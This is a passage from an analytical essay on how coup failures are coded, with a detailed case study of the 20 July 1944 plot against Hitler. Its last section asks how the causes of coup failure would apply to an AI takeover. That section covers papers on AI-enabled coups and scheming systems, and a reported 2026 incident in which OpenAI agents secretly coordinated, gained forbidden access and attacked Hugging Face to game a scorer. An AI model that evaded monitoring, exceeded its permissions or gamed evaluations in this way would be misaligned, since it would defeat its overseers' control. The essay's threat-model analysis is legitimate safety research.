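At the Spanish plotters' trial in 1982, several officers argued that they had believed they were acting with the king's approval. A coder who accepted this would record what may have been a rebellion as a misunderstanding among loyal officers. In Benin, the lieutenant colonel was on trial for glorifying a crime against the security of the state, so he had a strong reason to say that he was frightened rather than pleased. His lawyer argued that a real accomplice would have fled during the six months before his arrest. That is a fair point, but an accomplice who thought himself safe might also have stayed, and fleeing would have looked like a confession. If other sympathetic officers also played down their support, the coup will look weaker than it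 was, and coders will give too much credit to the defence.

### Victors' accounts

According to Timoneda and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of coup attempts take place in dictatorships. A dictator who survives an attempt usually controls the courts, the archives and much of the press, and he has reason to blame his rivals. Timoneda and colleagues examined dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that rulers rapidly concentrated power in their own hands after surviving a coup attempt.

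The record of a failed coup can depend heavily on the winning side, as it does in Benin. In July 2026 a special court sentenced the journalist Angela Kpeidja to 24 months in prison, 12 of them suspended, for two Facebook posts she wrote during the attempt, according to *Coup d'État déjoué au Bénin* (Amoussou, 2026). Benin Web TV's *CRIET* (2026) reports that prosecutors also sought five years for a young man whose posts included the claim that Talon had staged the coup to stay in power. In September an appeal court refused to release Candide Azannaï, an opposition party leader and former minister who had been in pre-trial detention for more than nine months. His supporters say nobody has produced proof of his guilt.

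People who risk prison for offering another account will mostly keep quiet. The plotters' own version is also incomplete because some of them have not been caught. Tognon (2026), in *Bénin : la traque des suspects du putsch manqué se poursuit*, reports that the authorities reissued their list of wanted suspects in July and offered a reward.

The claim that Talon staged the coup in Benin can be tested against an existing coding rule. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* codes an attempt as staged only if the ruler is the sole source of evidence for it and his opponents accuse him of arranging it. The Benin attempt meets the second condition but not the first, since the soldiers themselves appeared on television. Talon was also due to step down in April 2026 after two terms. Neither fact rules out a staged coup, but a coder following the rule would count this attempt as real.

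Coders can also overlook the role of people whom researchers rarely write about. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, argues that most research on military coups ignores civil society and concentrates on elites. A coder who relied on such research might attribute a coup's failure to the army's loyalty when crowds, like those around the Russian parliament in August 1991, contributed just as much.

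### Errors that the defence provoked

Defenders force some of what look like execution errors. The Turkish plotters in 2016 started early after their plan leaked, and even plotters who never made mistakes would then have had to choose between starting early and waiting for the police.

The coder doesn't count an action as an execution error if competent officers under the same pressure would probably have done the same. Instead, she marks the leak or defence that caused it. In Turkey, the early start would then count as a result of exposure.

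The difference could be large. In the example of 100 failures, suppose that 20 of the 50 that either change alone would have reversed involved errors the defence provoked. Those 20 move to the group that only a weaker defence would have reversed. Defence still explains 80% of the failures, but execution explains 50% instead of 70%.

### Using two coders

Two people should code each attempt independently, and neither should know what result the researchers expect. They should report how often they agreed before they discussed the cases and settled their differences.

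Simple agreement can be misleading, because coders who guess will often agree by luck. Suppose two coders answer the first question for 100 failures. Both say yes to 60, both say no to 20, and they disagree about the other 20, with each saying yes to ten. They agree on 80% of the failures, and each says yes to 70%. If they answered at random at that rate, they would still agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

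A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A value of 0.52 would mean that the coders agreed more often than they would by chance, but that many answers depended on who gave them.

Researchers should also publish each coder's totals. Here both coders would report that better execution could have reversed 70 failures, although they disagreed about 20 individual cases. Counting only the failures on which both said yes would give 60, and counting those on which at least one said yes would give 80. A range of 60% to 80% describes the evidence better than a single figure of 70%. High agreement wouldn't prove the answers right, because two coders who read the same victor's account can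 make the same mistake.

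## A worked case: the plot of 20 July 1944

On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb at his headquarters in East Prussia and to take over the government in Berlin. By midnight they had failed at both. None of the three main lists of coups starts before 1945, so the 50% estimate does not include this attempt. But historians have reconstructed the day in great detail, and popular accounts give at least eight reasons for the failure. That makes it a good case for applying the coder's two questions about better execution and a weaker defence.

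### The plotters and their plan

The central figure was Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, who had lost an eye, his right hand and two fingers of his left hand in North Africa in 1943. On 20 June 1944 he became chief of staff to Colonel General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army, the training and reserve units inside Germany. General Friedrich Olbricht, another leading plotter, ran the General Army Office under Fromm. Ludwig Beck, a retired chief of the army's general staff, had led the first plan to overthrow the regime in 1938 and was to become head of state. Fromm knew what his subordinates were doing but neither joined nor reported them.

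Soldiers had sworn an oath to Hitler personally, so the plotters couldn't simply order them to attack the regime. They used Operation Valkyrie instead, an official plan for mobilising the Replacement Army against internal unrest or an enemy airborne landing. Hoffmann (1984) explains in *Warum misslang das Attentat vom 20. Juli 1944?* that the plotters meant to issue the Valkyrie orders on the pretext that people in the Nazi Party were attempting a putsch. The troops would occupy the main government and party offices, believing they were defending the state.

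The plotters meant most of their own colleagues to believe the same story. The coup's headquarters was the Bendler Block, a group of military buildings in Berlin (German Resistance Memorial Center, *Historical Site*). Only a few of the people who worked there knew about the plot (Heinemann 2020, *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*).

The plotters had excellent access to Hitler but hardly any troops of their own. Stauffenberg, unlike most of the others, could attend Hitler's briefings. But the Replacement Army obeyed Fromm, so the plotters had to send out orders in his name. Beck held no command, and Hitler had thrown another plotter, Colonel General Erich Hoepner, out of the army. Although these men were senior officers by rank, they are better described as political outsiders because their ranks gave them so few soldiers.

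This shortage also explains why the plan required Stauffenberg to plant the bomb, escape, fly some 500 kilometres to Berlin and then lead the coup. Hoffmann calls this absurd by the standards of general staff planning. But the other plotters with access to Hitler lacked the will or the ability to kill him, and those in Berlin lacked the authority to take charge, so Stauffenberg had to do both jobs.

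### A false alarm

Stauffenberg made two false starts at Hitler's residence near Berchtesgaden, on 6 and 11 July. On 15 July he flew to the Wolf's Lair, the headquarters in East Prussia, while Olbricht and his chief of staff, Colonel Albrecht Mertz von Quirnheim, mobilised units around Berlin without waiting to hear whether the bomb had gone off.

The generals in the plot wanted Heinrich Himmler, who controlled the SS and the police, to die with Hitler, but Himmler was not at the briefing. According to Hoffmann, Stauffenberg telephoned Berlin to ask whether he should go ahead anyway. The generals couldn't decide, and about 15 minutes passed before he and Mertz decided for themselves that he should. By then the meeting was ending and he had missed his chance. Heinemann is more cautious and thinks nobody will ever fully establish why Stauffenberg did not act that day.

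The plotters passed the mobilisation off as an exercise, but Fromm saw through it and reprimanded Olbricht. They could not risk a second false alarm, so on 20 July they waited for news that Hitler was dead before sending out the first orders, which the original plan required them to send in the morning. As a result, they lost several hours' head start.

### Why Hitler survived

Stauffenberg and his aide, Lieutenant Werner von Haeften, landed near the Wolf's Lair at 10:15 a.m. on 20 July with two explosive charges. At about 12:25 p.m., as the officers set off for Hitler's briefing, Stauffenberg asked for somewhere to change his shirt. He and Haeften were preparing the bomb when a sergeant came to hurry them along, hitting Stauffenberg's back with the door and seeing the two men handling something. Stauffenberg went to the briefing with only one charge in his briefcase, put the briefcase down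 and left the room. The charge exploded at about 12:42 p.m., killing four people but leaving Hitler with only minor injuries. Haeften threw the other charge out of the car on the way to the airfield.

*The Conference Room at the "Wolf's Lair" after the Assassination Attempt*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the three usual explanations for Hitler's survival. Stauffenberg had time to arm only one charge, somebody nudged the briefcase under a massive table, and the meeting took place in a barracks instead of a bunker.

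Hoffmann calls it a legend that the briefing was suddenly moved to a different building. Briefings had taken place in a light wooden annex even before workers began reinforcing Hitler's bunker. The Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg, a German website for teachers, still says that this work forced the briefing out of its usual bunker. Hitler was living in the guest bunker during the work, as Helmecke notes in a guide to the site, but Hoffmann found that its rooms were too small for briefings. Stauffenberg had attended a briefing in the same hut on 15 July, so he knew that it had five large windows.

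People talked a great deal at the time about somebody having moved the briefcase. The investigators found no reason to believe it, though Hoffmann doesn't rule it out. He adds that Stauffenberg couldn't know where Hitler would be standing, or whether anyone would move an unattended case, so he needed a bomb that would kill everybody in the room. If somebody did move the case, it mattered only because the bomb was half its intended size.

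The police explosives expert concluded that nobody in the room would have survived both charges. Hoffmann therefore attributes the failure of the assassination "with great certainty" to the charge that Stauffenberg left out. Lack of time could explain why he did not arm it, but it would have exploded with the other one anyway, and putting it into the briefcase would have taken seconds. Hoffmann infers that the sergeant's interruption made the two men think somebody had seen through them, and that they slipped up under the strain. Both men died that night and left no account that could confirm this.

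A coder should mark leaving out the second charge as an execution error, since most competent officers would probably have packed both. She should also mark chance, because the sergeant who interrupted the arming suspected nothing and was only doing his job.

### Berlin, from lunch to midnight

General Erich Fellgiebel, the armed forces' chief of signals, was supposed to tell Berlin the result and then block communications from the Wolf's Lair. He did both, but he reported that something terrible had happened and that the Führer was alive. The plotters in Berlin did not know whether Stauffenberg was dead, under arrest or on his way back. No plan for this situation has ever been found, and Olbricht, Hoepner and Fellgiebel's chief of staff went to lunch.

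Historians disagree about how much time the plotters then wasted. Hoffmann writes that they did practically nothing until Stauffenberg returned, while Heinemann writes that Mertz was sending out preparatory Valkyrie orders from 2 p.m. Heinemann is probably closer to the truth, because the guard battalion, the most important unit in Berlin, received its orders shortly after 4 p.m., and Stauffenberg did not reach his office until about 4:30. Even so, the battalion's orders came more than three hours after the explosion.

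Fellgiebel's block on communications had not lasted. The Spectator (2004) lists the plotters' failure to cut off the headquarters among their blunders, but Hoffmann doubts that anyone could have isolated it completely. Destroying the equipment would have taken many people, and the defenders could quickly have connected mobile exchanges to the cables. By the time Stauffenberg reached Berlin, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, who had been in the room with Hitler, had told Fromm by telephone that Hitler was alive.

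Fromm therefore refused to take part in the coup and declared Stauffenberg under arrest. The plotters locked him up and kept issuing orders in his name. Hitler's headquarters long believed that the orders came from Fromm, so his refusal did less immediate damage than it might seem, and far less than he did once he was free.

From 5 p.m. the radio repeatedly reported that Hitler had survived an attack. According to German History in Documents and Images, the plotters had planned to occupy every transmitter. Spartacus Educational's *The 1944 July Plot* adds that they planned to broadcast speeches by Beck, Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben and the conservative politician Carl Goerdeler. Troops occupied Broadcasting House in Berlin, but the Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg reports that the director there broke a promise to stop the programmes and kept announcing that Hitler was alive. The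 signals officers who were supposed to take over the media never arrived, so the plotters did not control the broadcasts.

In most of Germany's military districts, the plotters' telex announcing Hitler's death arrived at the same time as radio reports that he had survived. Most commanders waited. Each knew that the others had probably heard the radio too, so none could expect the rest to join.

Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion, had a reputation as a fanatical Nazi. The city commandant, Lieutenant General Paul von Hase, was in the plot and expected Remer to obey as long as he believed the cover story. Remer obeyed at first, and his troops began sealing off the government quarter soon after 5 p.m. But one of his officers, who in civilian life worked for Joseph Goebbels's Propaganda Ministry, became suspicious and brought Remer to Goebbels. At about 7 p.m. Goebbels put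 Remer through to Hitler by telephone, and Hitler gave him command of all the troops in Berlin.

Officers on Olbricht's own staff defeated the plotters before Remer's soldiers arrived, although accounts of the plot often treat this call as the turning point. Heinemann noticed that Remer took about five hours after the call to deal with the Bendler Block, which was a ten-minute walk away. His first soldiers reached it at about 11:30 p.m. At 9 p.m., Lieutenant Colonel Franz Herber and several colleagues had asked Olbricht what was going on, and he could not give them a convincing answer. Herber, who was responsible for weapons, armed a group of officers. There was shooting in the corridors at about 10:30 p.m., and the group overpowered the plotters and freed Fromm.

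Heinemann checked the personnel files of Herber and two of the others and found typical staff officers with no record of unusual zeal for the regime. He suggests they may have acted out of ambition, loyalty to their oath, resentment that their superiors had not trusted them, or fear of ending up on the losing side. Singh's account of coups would predict the last of these motives.

Fromm had Stauffenberg, Olbricht, Mertz and Haeften shot around midnight, which also silenced four men who could have said how much he knew about the plot. Beck died the same night. The regime executed Fromm the following March.

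Heinemann also finds that the SS units, the Gestapo and the air force in Berlin did nothing to save the regime, and that the authorities later tried to hide this from the public. According to the Landesbildungsserver, the SS took control of Broadcasting House at about 6:30 p.m., which suggests that "nothing" is a little too strong. Still, the authorities had good reason to emphasise Remer's role, and they promoted him two ranks to colonel. A coder who relied on the official version would credit the wrong defenders.

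### Paris

The plotters' orders worked better in Paris. General Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, the military commander in France, belonged to the conspiracy. His troops arrested the leading members of the SS and its security service that evening and prepared to shoot them. Stülpnagel could give orders on his own authority, while Stauffenberg had to borrow a superior's name and invent a new chain of command.

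Stülpnagel needed the support of Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander-in-chief in the west, who refused to act once he knew that Hitler was alive. The army in Paris released its prisoners the same night. Command over troops was enough to start the coup there but not to keep it going after news came that Hitler had survived. The comparison with Berlin is imperfect, since Stülpnagel's men were also much further from Goebbels and Hitler's other loyalists.

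### Winning with Hitler alive

Some of the plotters wanted to act whether or not Hitler died. According to Spartacus Educational, Henning von Tresckow, a staff officer who had helped Stauffenberg plan the coup, told him in a message that "the attempt to seize power in the capital must be undertaken" even if the assassination failed. Tresckow wanted to show the world that the German resistance had dared to act. Hoffmann thinks Stauffenberg knew he might be sacrificing himself for a gesture but also hoped to shorten the war.

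Motives like these lower the launch threshold. Suppose that making the attempt is worth V to a plotter, whatever the result. He then gains G + V if the coup succeeds and loses L − V if it fails, so his threshold is (L − V)/(G + L) instead of L/(G + L). If L = G and V is 80% of L, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%. Stauffenberg's decision to act is therefore poor evidence that he thought the coup was likely to work.

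Given that Hitler survived the bomb, the plotters' best chance would have been to start earlier. Remer needed roughly an hour to get his men moving. If he had received his orders at 1 p.m., he could have sealed off the government quarter soon after 2 p.m., almost three hours before the first radio report, and perhaps arrested Goebbels.

But the plan depended on the lie that Hitler was dead, which he could expose by telephone. He was hundreds of kilometres away, under heavy guard, and the plotters could interrupt his communications but not destroy them. Hoffmann concludes that the coup was impossible without his death. Heinemann agrees, noting that the plotters could not find enough support even in their own offices, where some people had known each other for years. About a 5% chance of success, or 10% with a much faster start, seems generous.

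### Winning with Hitler dead

Hoffmann thinks the coup had almost no chance of success even if the bomb had killed Hitler. Stauffenberg might not have escaped from the headquarters. The plotters in Berlin had already hesitated on 15 July. Himmler still controlled the SS and the police, and Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, was Hitler's presumptive successor. An article on HistoryNet also argues that the coup would have failed and that Göring and Himmler would have prevailed.

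These are good arguments, but some are weaker than they look. Stauffenberg did escape. The SS and the Gestapo responded slowly on the day, though they might have acted sooner if the army itself had not suppressed the coup. Two charges would probably also have killed Keitel, who gave Fromm the news that turned him against the plotters. Hoffmann himself expected Fromm to join once success looked certain. With Hitler dead, he could not have telephoned Remer and there would have been no announcement that he was alive, although Goebbels could still have called the plotters traitors.

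If the bomb had killed Hitler, the plotters' chances would probably have risen above the starting estimate of 30% to 35% for officers outside the ruling circle, since coups do better when the plotters capture the ruler. The hesitation in Berlin and the survival of Himmler and Göring would probably have lowered them again. About 30% is a reasonable guess, though anything from 15% to 50% would be defensible.

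The plotters could not have escaped defeat in the war, and The Spectator notes that they disagreed about what to do next. Many wanted to make peace with the Western Allies and keep fighting in the east, which the Allies would never have accepted. The seven-day rule would have counted the coup as a success even if the Allies had occupied Germany soon afterwards.

### The failures, coded

The table applies the two questions to each of the eight failures, changing one thing at a time. The percentages are rough judgements. A dash means there was no error to correct or no defence to remove.

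| Commonly cited failure | Coding | Chance of winning without the error or accident | Chance of winning without that part of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two charges left out | Execution error, with some chance | 30% | – |
| Meeting in a lighter building | Not a cause, because Stauffenberg expected it | – | – |
| Briefcase moved | Chance, if it happened | Under 10% | – |
| Headquarters not fully cut off | Defender strength | – | 10% |
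| Hours lost in Berlin | Execution error, partly forced by the false alarm | 10% | – |
| Radio not controlled | Execution error | 5% | – |
| Fromm's refusal | Defender strength | – | 5% |
| Remer's call with Hitler | Defender strength | – | 5% |

The figure for the briefcase, about 8%, is the product of three assumed probabilities: 50% that somebody moved it, 50% that the move saved Hitler, and 30% that the coup would have succeeded if he had died.

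Fromm's refusal, the radio reports and Remer's call all depended on Hitler's survival, so counting the eight failures as separate causes would make the plotters look more incompetent than they were.

The most important defence, which the usual list omits, was the army's unwillingness to act against Hitler while he lived. If his officers had felt no more loyalty to him than most officers feel to a dictator, the same plan might have had about a 30% chance of success even after the bomb failed to kill him. More commanders would probably have followed Stülpnagel's example, and Herber's group might not have moved against the plotters.

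A coder who had to answer yes or no would say no to both questions, since neither better execution nor a weaker defence makes success more likely than not. Those answers would hide that the missing charge lowered the plotters' chance of success by perhaps 30 percentage points, while the lighter building did not lower it at all. Hoffmann's near-certainty about the charge applies only to the assassination, and the coup still had to succeed afterwards.

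The plotters had kept their secret for a long time, so exposure is not a good explanation for this failure. If only 20 people had known about the plot between March 1943 and July 1944, and each had carried an illustrative 0.5% risk per month of exposing it, the plot would have had a 20% chance of staying secret for those 16 months. Far more people knew and the secret still held, so the real risk per person was probably lower. One reason may be that the Gestapo could penetrate the armed forces only to a limited extent, as German History in Documents and Images points out. Another is that people like Fromm knew and said nothing.

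The 20 July plot is a counterexample to the idea that a police state needs its secret police to defeat a coup, since a few staff officers were mainly responsible for defeating this one. But a single case can't show how often coups fail because of one slip. People remember the plot partly because it came so close to killing Hitler, and failures in which one slip mattered so much are probably rarer among all failed coups than among the well-remembered ones.

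### The earlier attempts

The bomb of 20 July was the last in a series of plans to kill Hitler. In March 1943, Tresckow's group put a bomb on Hitler's aircraft, but it did not go off. Eight days later, Colonel Rudolf-Christoph von Gersdorff carried explosives to an exhibition in Berlin, prepared to die with Hitler, but Hitler left after a few minutes. Later that year, Axel von dem Bussche planned to blow himself up while modelling new army uniforms for Hitler, but Hitler cancelled the presentation, according to UNC Charlotte. Ewald-Heinrich von Kleist and Eberhard von Breitenbuch were each ready to kill him in early 1944, but neither had the opportunity.

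Stauffenberg's four trips in July bring the total to nine occasions on which somebody was ready, or nearly ready, to kill Hitler. The count is uncertain. The New York Review of Books, for example, calls 20 July Stauffenberg's third try, not his fourth.

Nine failures would be unlikely if each occasion had offered a good chance. If the chance of killing Hitler was the same each time and the occasions were independent, the results would be:

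| Chance of killing Hitler each time | Chance that all nine attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 4% |

The chance on each occasion was therefore probably below 30%. A group with a 10% chance each time would still have had a 61% chance of killing Hitler at least once in nine tries, so persistence can make up for poor odds if the plotters survive each failure and keep their secret. These plotters did both until the bomb exploded. All these tries would appear in lists of coup attempts as one failed attempt at most.

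Hitler changed his plans so often that the habit protected him, whether or not he intended it to. Hoffmann attributes the failures of Bussche, Kleist and Breitenbuch to circumstances and coincidence, and each cancelled appointment does look like bad luck on its own, but a coder who marked them all as chance would miss this protection.

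## Deciding which causes of failure would apply to an AI

Each cause of failure in the coup record has to be checked separately, because some would matter less if the plotters were AI systems and others would matter more. For example, Hitler probably survived on 20 July 1944 because Stauffenberg, interrupted by a sergeant opening the door, left half of the explosive out of his briefcase. An AI would not have lost its nerve at the interruption, but it also would not have had the staff post that got Stauffenberg into the room with Hitler. An AI might also fail in ways that human plotters never have.

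### How writers on AI risk use coups

The argument of *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, rests on the fact that a coup needs people to cooperate. They write that soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt one because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that fully replaced soldiers would remove that obstacle. The whole army would not have to be automated, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other units from intervening.

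The argument is about human leaders, but part of it applies to AI takeover. Once machines can do the fighting, a takeover no longer depends on persuading soldiers, whether the machines obey a general or pursue their own goals. *AI-enabled coups* describes a mixed case, in which a leader seizes power with AI systems that hide their real goals and later loses it to them. But three of the paper's four military routes to a coup begin only after a state has widely deployed autonomous weapons. A head of state can push for that deployment and give it a legal justification, while an AI acting for itself would have to rely on people deploying the weapons for other reasons.

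*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the Chilean coup of 1973 mainly as a precedent for speed and surprise. Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, but six months later he could do little to stop the armed forces from overthrowing him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. The paper suggests that an AI could coordinate a similar takeover remotely, with as little warning as conspiring officers give.

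Chile is a weaker precedent than it looks. On 29 June 1973, less than three months before the coup, a lieutenant colonel sent tanks against the presidential palace, and the army's commander, General Carlos Prats, put down the revolt within hours. Prats resigned in August, and his successor, Augusto Pinochet, joined the heads of the other services in the September coup. The president and the army were the same both times, but the plotters held very different positions. An AI would start closer to the lieutenant colonel than to Pinochet unless people had given it a military command. The June revolt also gave warning of the September coup.

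### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far of AI systems acting together against human controls comes from a cyberattack. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that use software tools to work through tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

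The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to do so and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt were outside investigators from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

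They wanted to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The investigators infer what the agents believed from the reasoning the models write out before acting, which may not fully show those beliefs. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,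 reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive.

This incident provides some evidence about exposure, coordination and error. It provides none about how soldiers or governments would react to an AI, and a single incident can't establish a success rate.

### Exposure

Every human recruit might reveal the plot. An AI that needed no human recruits would avoid this risk, and its copies would have no careers to protect by informing on it. In the person-months formula, n would count only people, so it could be close to zero.

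On the other hand, an AI runs on computers that belong to somebody else. Two officers can plot on a walk in the woods and leave no trace, but an AI's actions usually leave logs, and its developers can often read its reasoning too. If 1,000 agents are involved, and each has an independent 1% chance of being caught in time by someone reading its log, the chance that none of them is caught is about 0.004%.

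That calculation is far too optimistic about the defenders, because their mistakes are not independent. If there is a 30% chance that nobody who reads the logs understands what they mean, the chance of discovery can't rise above 70%, however many agents take part. Something like this happened at OpenAI:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
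| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent's messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repairs a service that the agents had overloaded, which also erases their messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of some Hugging Face servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
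| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI began its investigation 68 days after the first message and 11 days after the agents set up the new board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the messages seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face also noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, it learned that they had already been revoked.

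Later agents could be harder or easier to catch than these. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool a scorer, so a system that tried to hide from people might have stayed undiscovered for longer. But OpenAI had also relaxed its safeguards for the test, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own product and already knew what to look for.

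Discovery would also do more damage to an AI's plan than to most human plots. The authorities can arrest one conspirator and miss the rest, but a developer that finds a problem in one copy can withdraw the whole model, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the model behind most of the attack. This works only if the developer can reach every running copy.

An AI's plot could also be exposed, but the risk depends less on the number of conspirators and more on whether anybody is watching, understands what they see and acts on it. There is no good reason to assume that the risk would be lower for an AI than for officers plotting a coup, especially if the AI's plan takes months.

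### Miscoordination

Copies of one model start with the same abilities and tendencies, so they may be able to act together much more easily than officers can. Suppose a plan needs ten teams, and each has a 90% chance of reading the situation correctly. If the teams err independently, all ten get it right about 35% of the time, but if they are copies that always reach the same conclusion, all ten get it right 90% of the time.

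In the other 10% of cases, though, every copy is wrong. This matters most for plans that can succeed even if some teams make mistakes. If the plan needs only one team out of ten to read the situation correctly, independent teams almost never fail, while identical copies still fail one time in ten.

The July incident fits both parts of this. More than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on it when the attack accelerated. Over 90% of them quickly took part without being promised a reward, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says that the agents did not free-ride and that some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something useful. Officers in Ghana, by contrast,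 told Singh that they waited to see who would win.

But the agents also shared a mistaken belief about the scorer, and hundreds of them spent days acting on it. A mixed group of people might have included someone who doubted the belief and tested it by submitting an answer.

The agents did not always cooperate well either. OpenAI describes agents blocking each other's work and ignoring requests to pause. The attack depended on a few coordinators and, like many coups, lost momentum when its leaders were gone. By the morning of 12 July, all the main coordinators the investigators identified had reached the end of their runs, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply. The lack of useful results also contributed to the decline.

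Copies of an AI would therefore probably have less miscoordination among themselves than human plotters do. But most of the miscoordination in coups involves officers outside the plot who haven't yet chosen a side. If the undecided people in an AI takeover are human, the copies' ability to coordinate with each other does not solve this problem.

### Execution error

Plotters make many of their mistakes under strain, as Stauffenberg seems to have done when he left out the second charge. The Soviet committee of 1991 cancelled its attack at the last moment, and the Turkish plotters of 2016 lost touch with their own commandos. An AI does not get tired or frightened, can do many things at once and may know more than any general staff. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July, working together, reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached,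 even over a long run.

However, no AI has taken over a country, so none could learn from experience how people react to an attempt. Most human plotters are beginners too, but they have spent years giving orders to soldiers and know which colleagues drink, complain or bear grudges. In countries like Syria, where coups were frequent until 1970, plotters had also seen others try. An AI would have to learn mostly from written accounts, many of them by survivors with something to hide.

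The July incident also suggests that agents can carry out each step skillfully and still misunderstand the overall situation. The agents were technically capable, but they knew their target only from documents. They had read a published description of the test and wrongly assumed that OpenAI's version worked the same way. By the coder's rule, this might not even count as an execution error, since competent people with the same information could have assumed the same thing. An AI planning a takeover would have the same difficulty judging an army's real loyalties, which no document records accurately.

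Errors caused by nerves, fatigue and poor communication would therefore mostly disappear, while errors caused by false beliefs would remain. Nobody has sorted past execution errors in this way, so the share that would disappear is unknown. In a long plan, even a low error rate at each step could add up to a high chance of failure.

### Position

The plotters' position affects their chances of success more than anything else researchers have measured. Elite officers succeed 76% of the time and combat officers 29%. An AI has no rank, so its position would consist only of its access.

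That access could become very wide without any overt move. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will first work inside the companies that build them, where outsiders know little about their safeguards and permissions. They worry most about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. A company that used such a system to automate its research might give it more and more resources without realising that it was scheming. A general may need 30 years to reach the top of an army, with many people judging his loyalty on the way up, whereas an AI could receive comparable access to a company's systems within months of its training.

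The agents in July went further than their developer had allowed. They started in environments that were supposed to be isolated and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Cotra concludes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating on tests that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks a takeover would start with the AI company, where agents would keep a hidden group of copies running, bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. By then, governments and armies might depend on AI that the group controlled. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months.

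Readers of her post asked how control of a company would turn into control of a country. One listed possible routes, including robots and weapons, and doubted that most would be available in six months. Another replied that she expected only the hidden group of copies to exist by then. The weak point in her estimate is that she measures progress by the agents' behaviour, such as how many cooperated and how ambitious they were. The coup record suggests that behaviour is the smaller part of the problem for plotters who start without authority over soldiers.

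Access is also different from authority. Soldiers are legally bound to obey a chief of staff's orders and are used to doing so. Plotters without authority can issue orders in the name of someone who has it, as Stauffenberg did with Fromm, but that worked for only a few hours. An AI with access to a ministry's computers could likewise lose that access as soon as officials stopped trusting the computers, unless the officials could no longer manage without them.

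A system confined to a company's computers would therefore start in a worse position than the average combat officer. The same system might be in a better position than any chief of staff if a government had put it in charge of its weapons, communications and payroll. People will decide which of these positions AI systems are closer to, mostly for reasons unrelated to coups.

### Defenders

A government facing a coup has to fight its own soldiers, and both sides are usually reluctant to shoot people they trained with. Nobody would feel the same reluctance about switching off a computer. Foreign governments often accept a coup once it has succeeded, but they sometimes help to defeat one, as two did in Benin in 2025 against a coup led by a lieutenant colonel. They would have a much stronger reason to intervene against an AI, because it might threaten them next.

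The best argument on the other side is that if hospitals, power grids and armies ran on the same AI systems, switching them off could do more harm than many officials would accept, at least until they were sure what was happening. Governments might also waste time suspecting one another.

Other AI systems might be among the defenders. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that armies buy AI from several developers and that no single developer's systems be enough to seize power. This resembles counterbalancing and might fail in similar ways. De Bruin's research suggests that a second army helps defeat coups mainly because its members have their own reasons to resist. A second AI would need an equivalent, such as training that made it reliably report or block other systems.

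The July incident is discouraging on this point, though the evidence is thin. Two of OpenAI's models took part, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, but nearly all the others that found the message board during the attack joined in. OpenAI had not asked either model to watch the other, and systems from rival developers that were trained to look for misbehavior might act quite differently.

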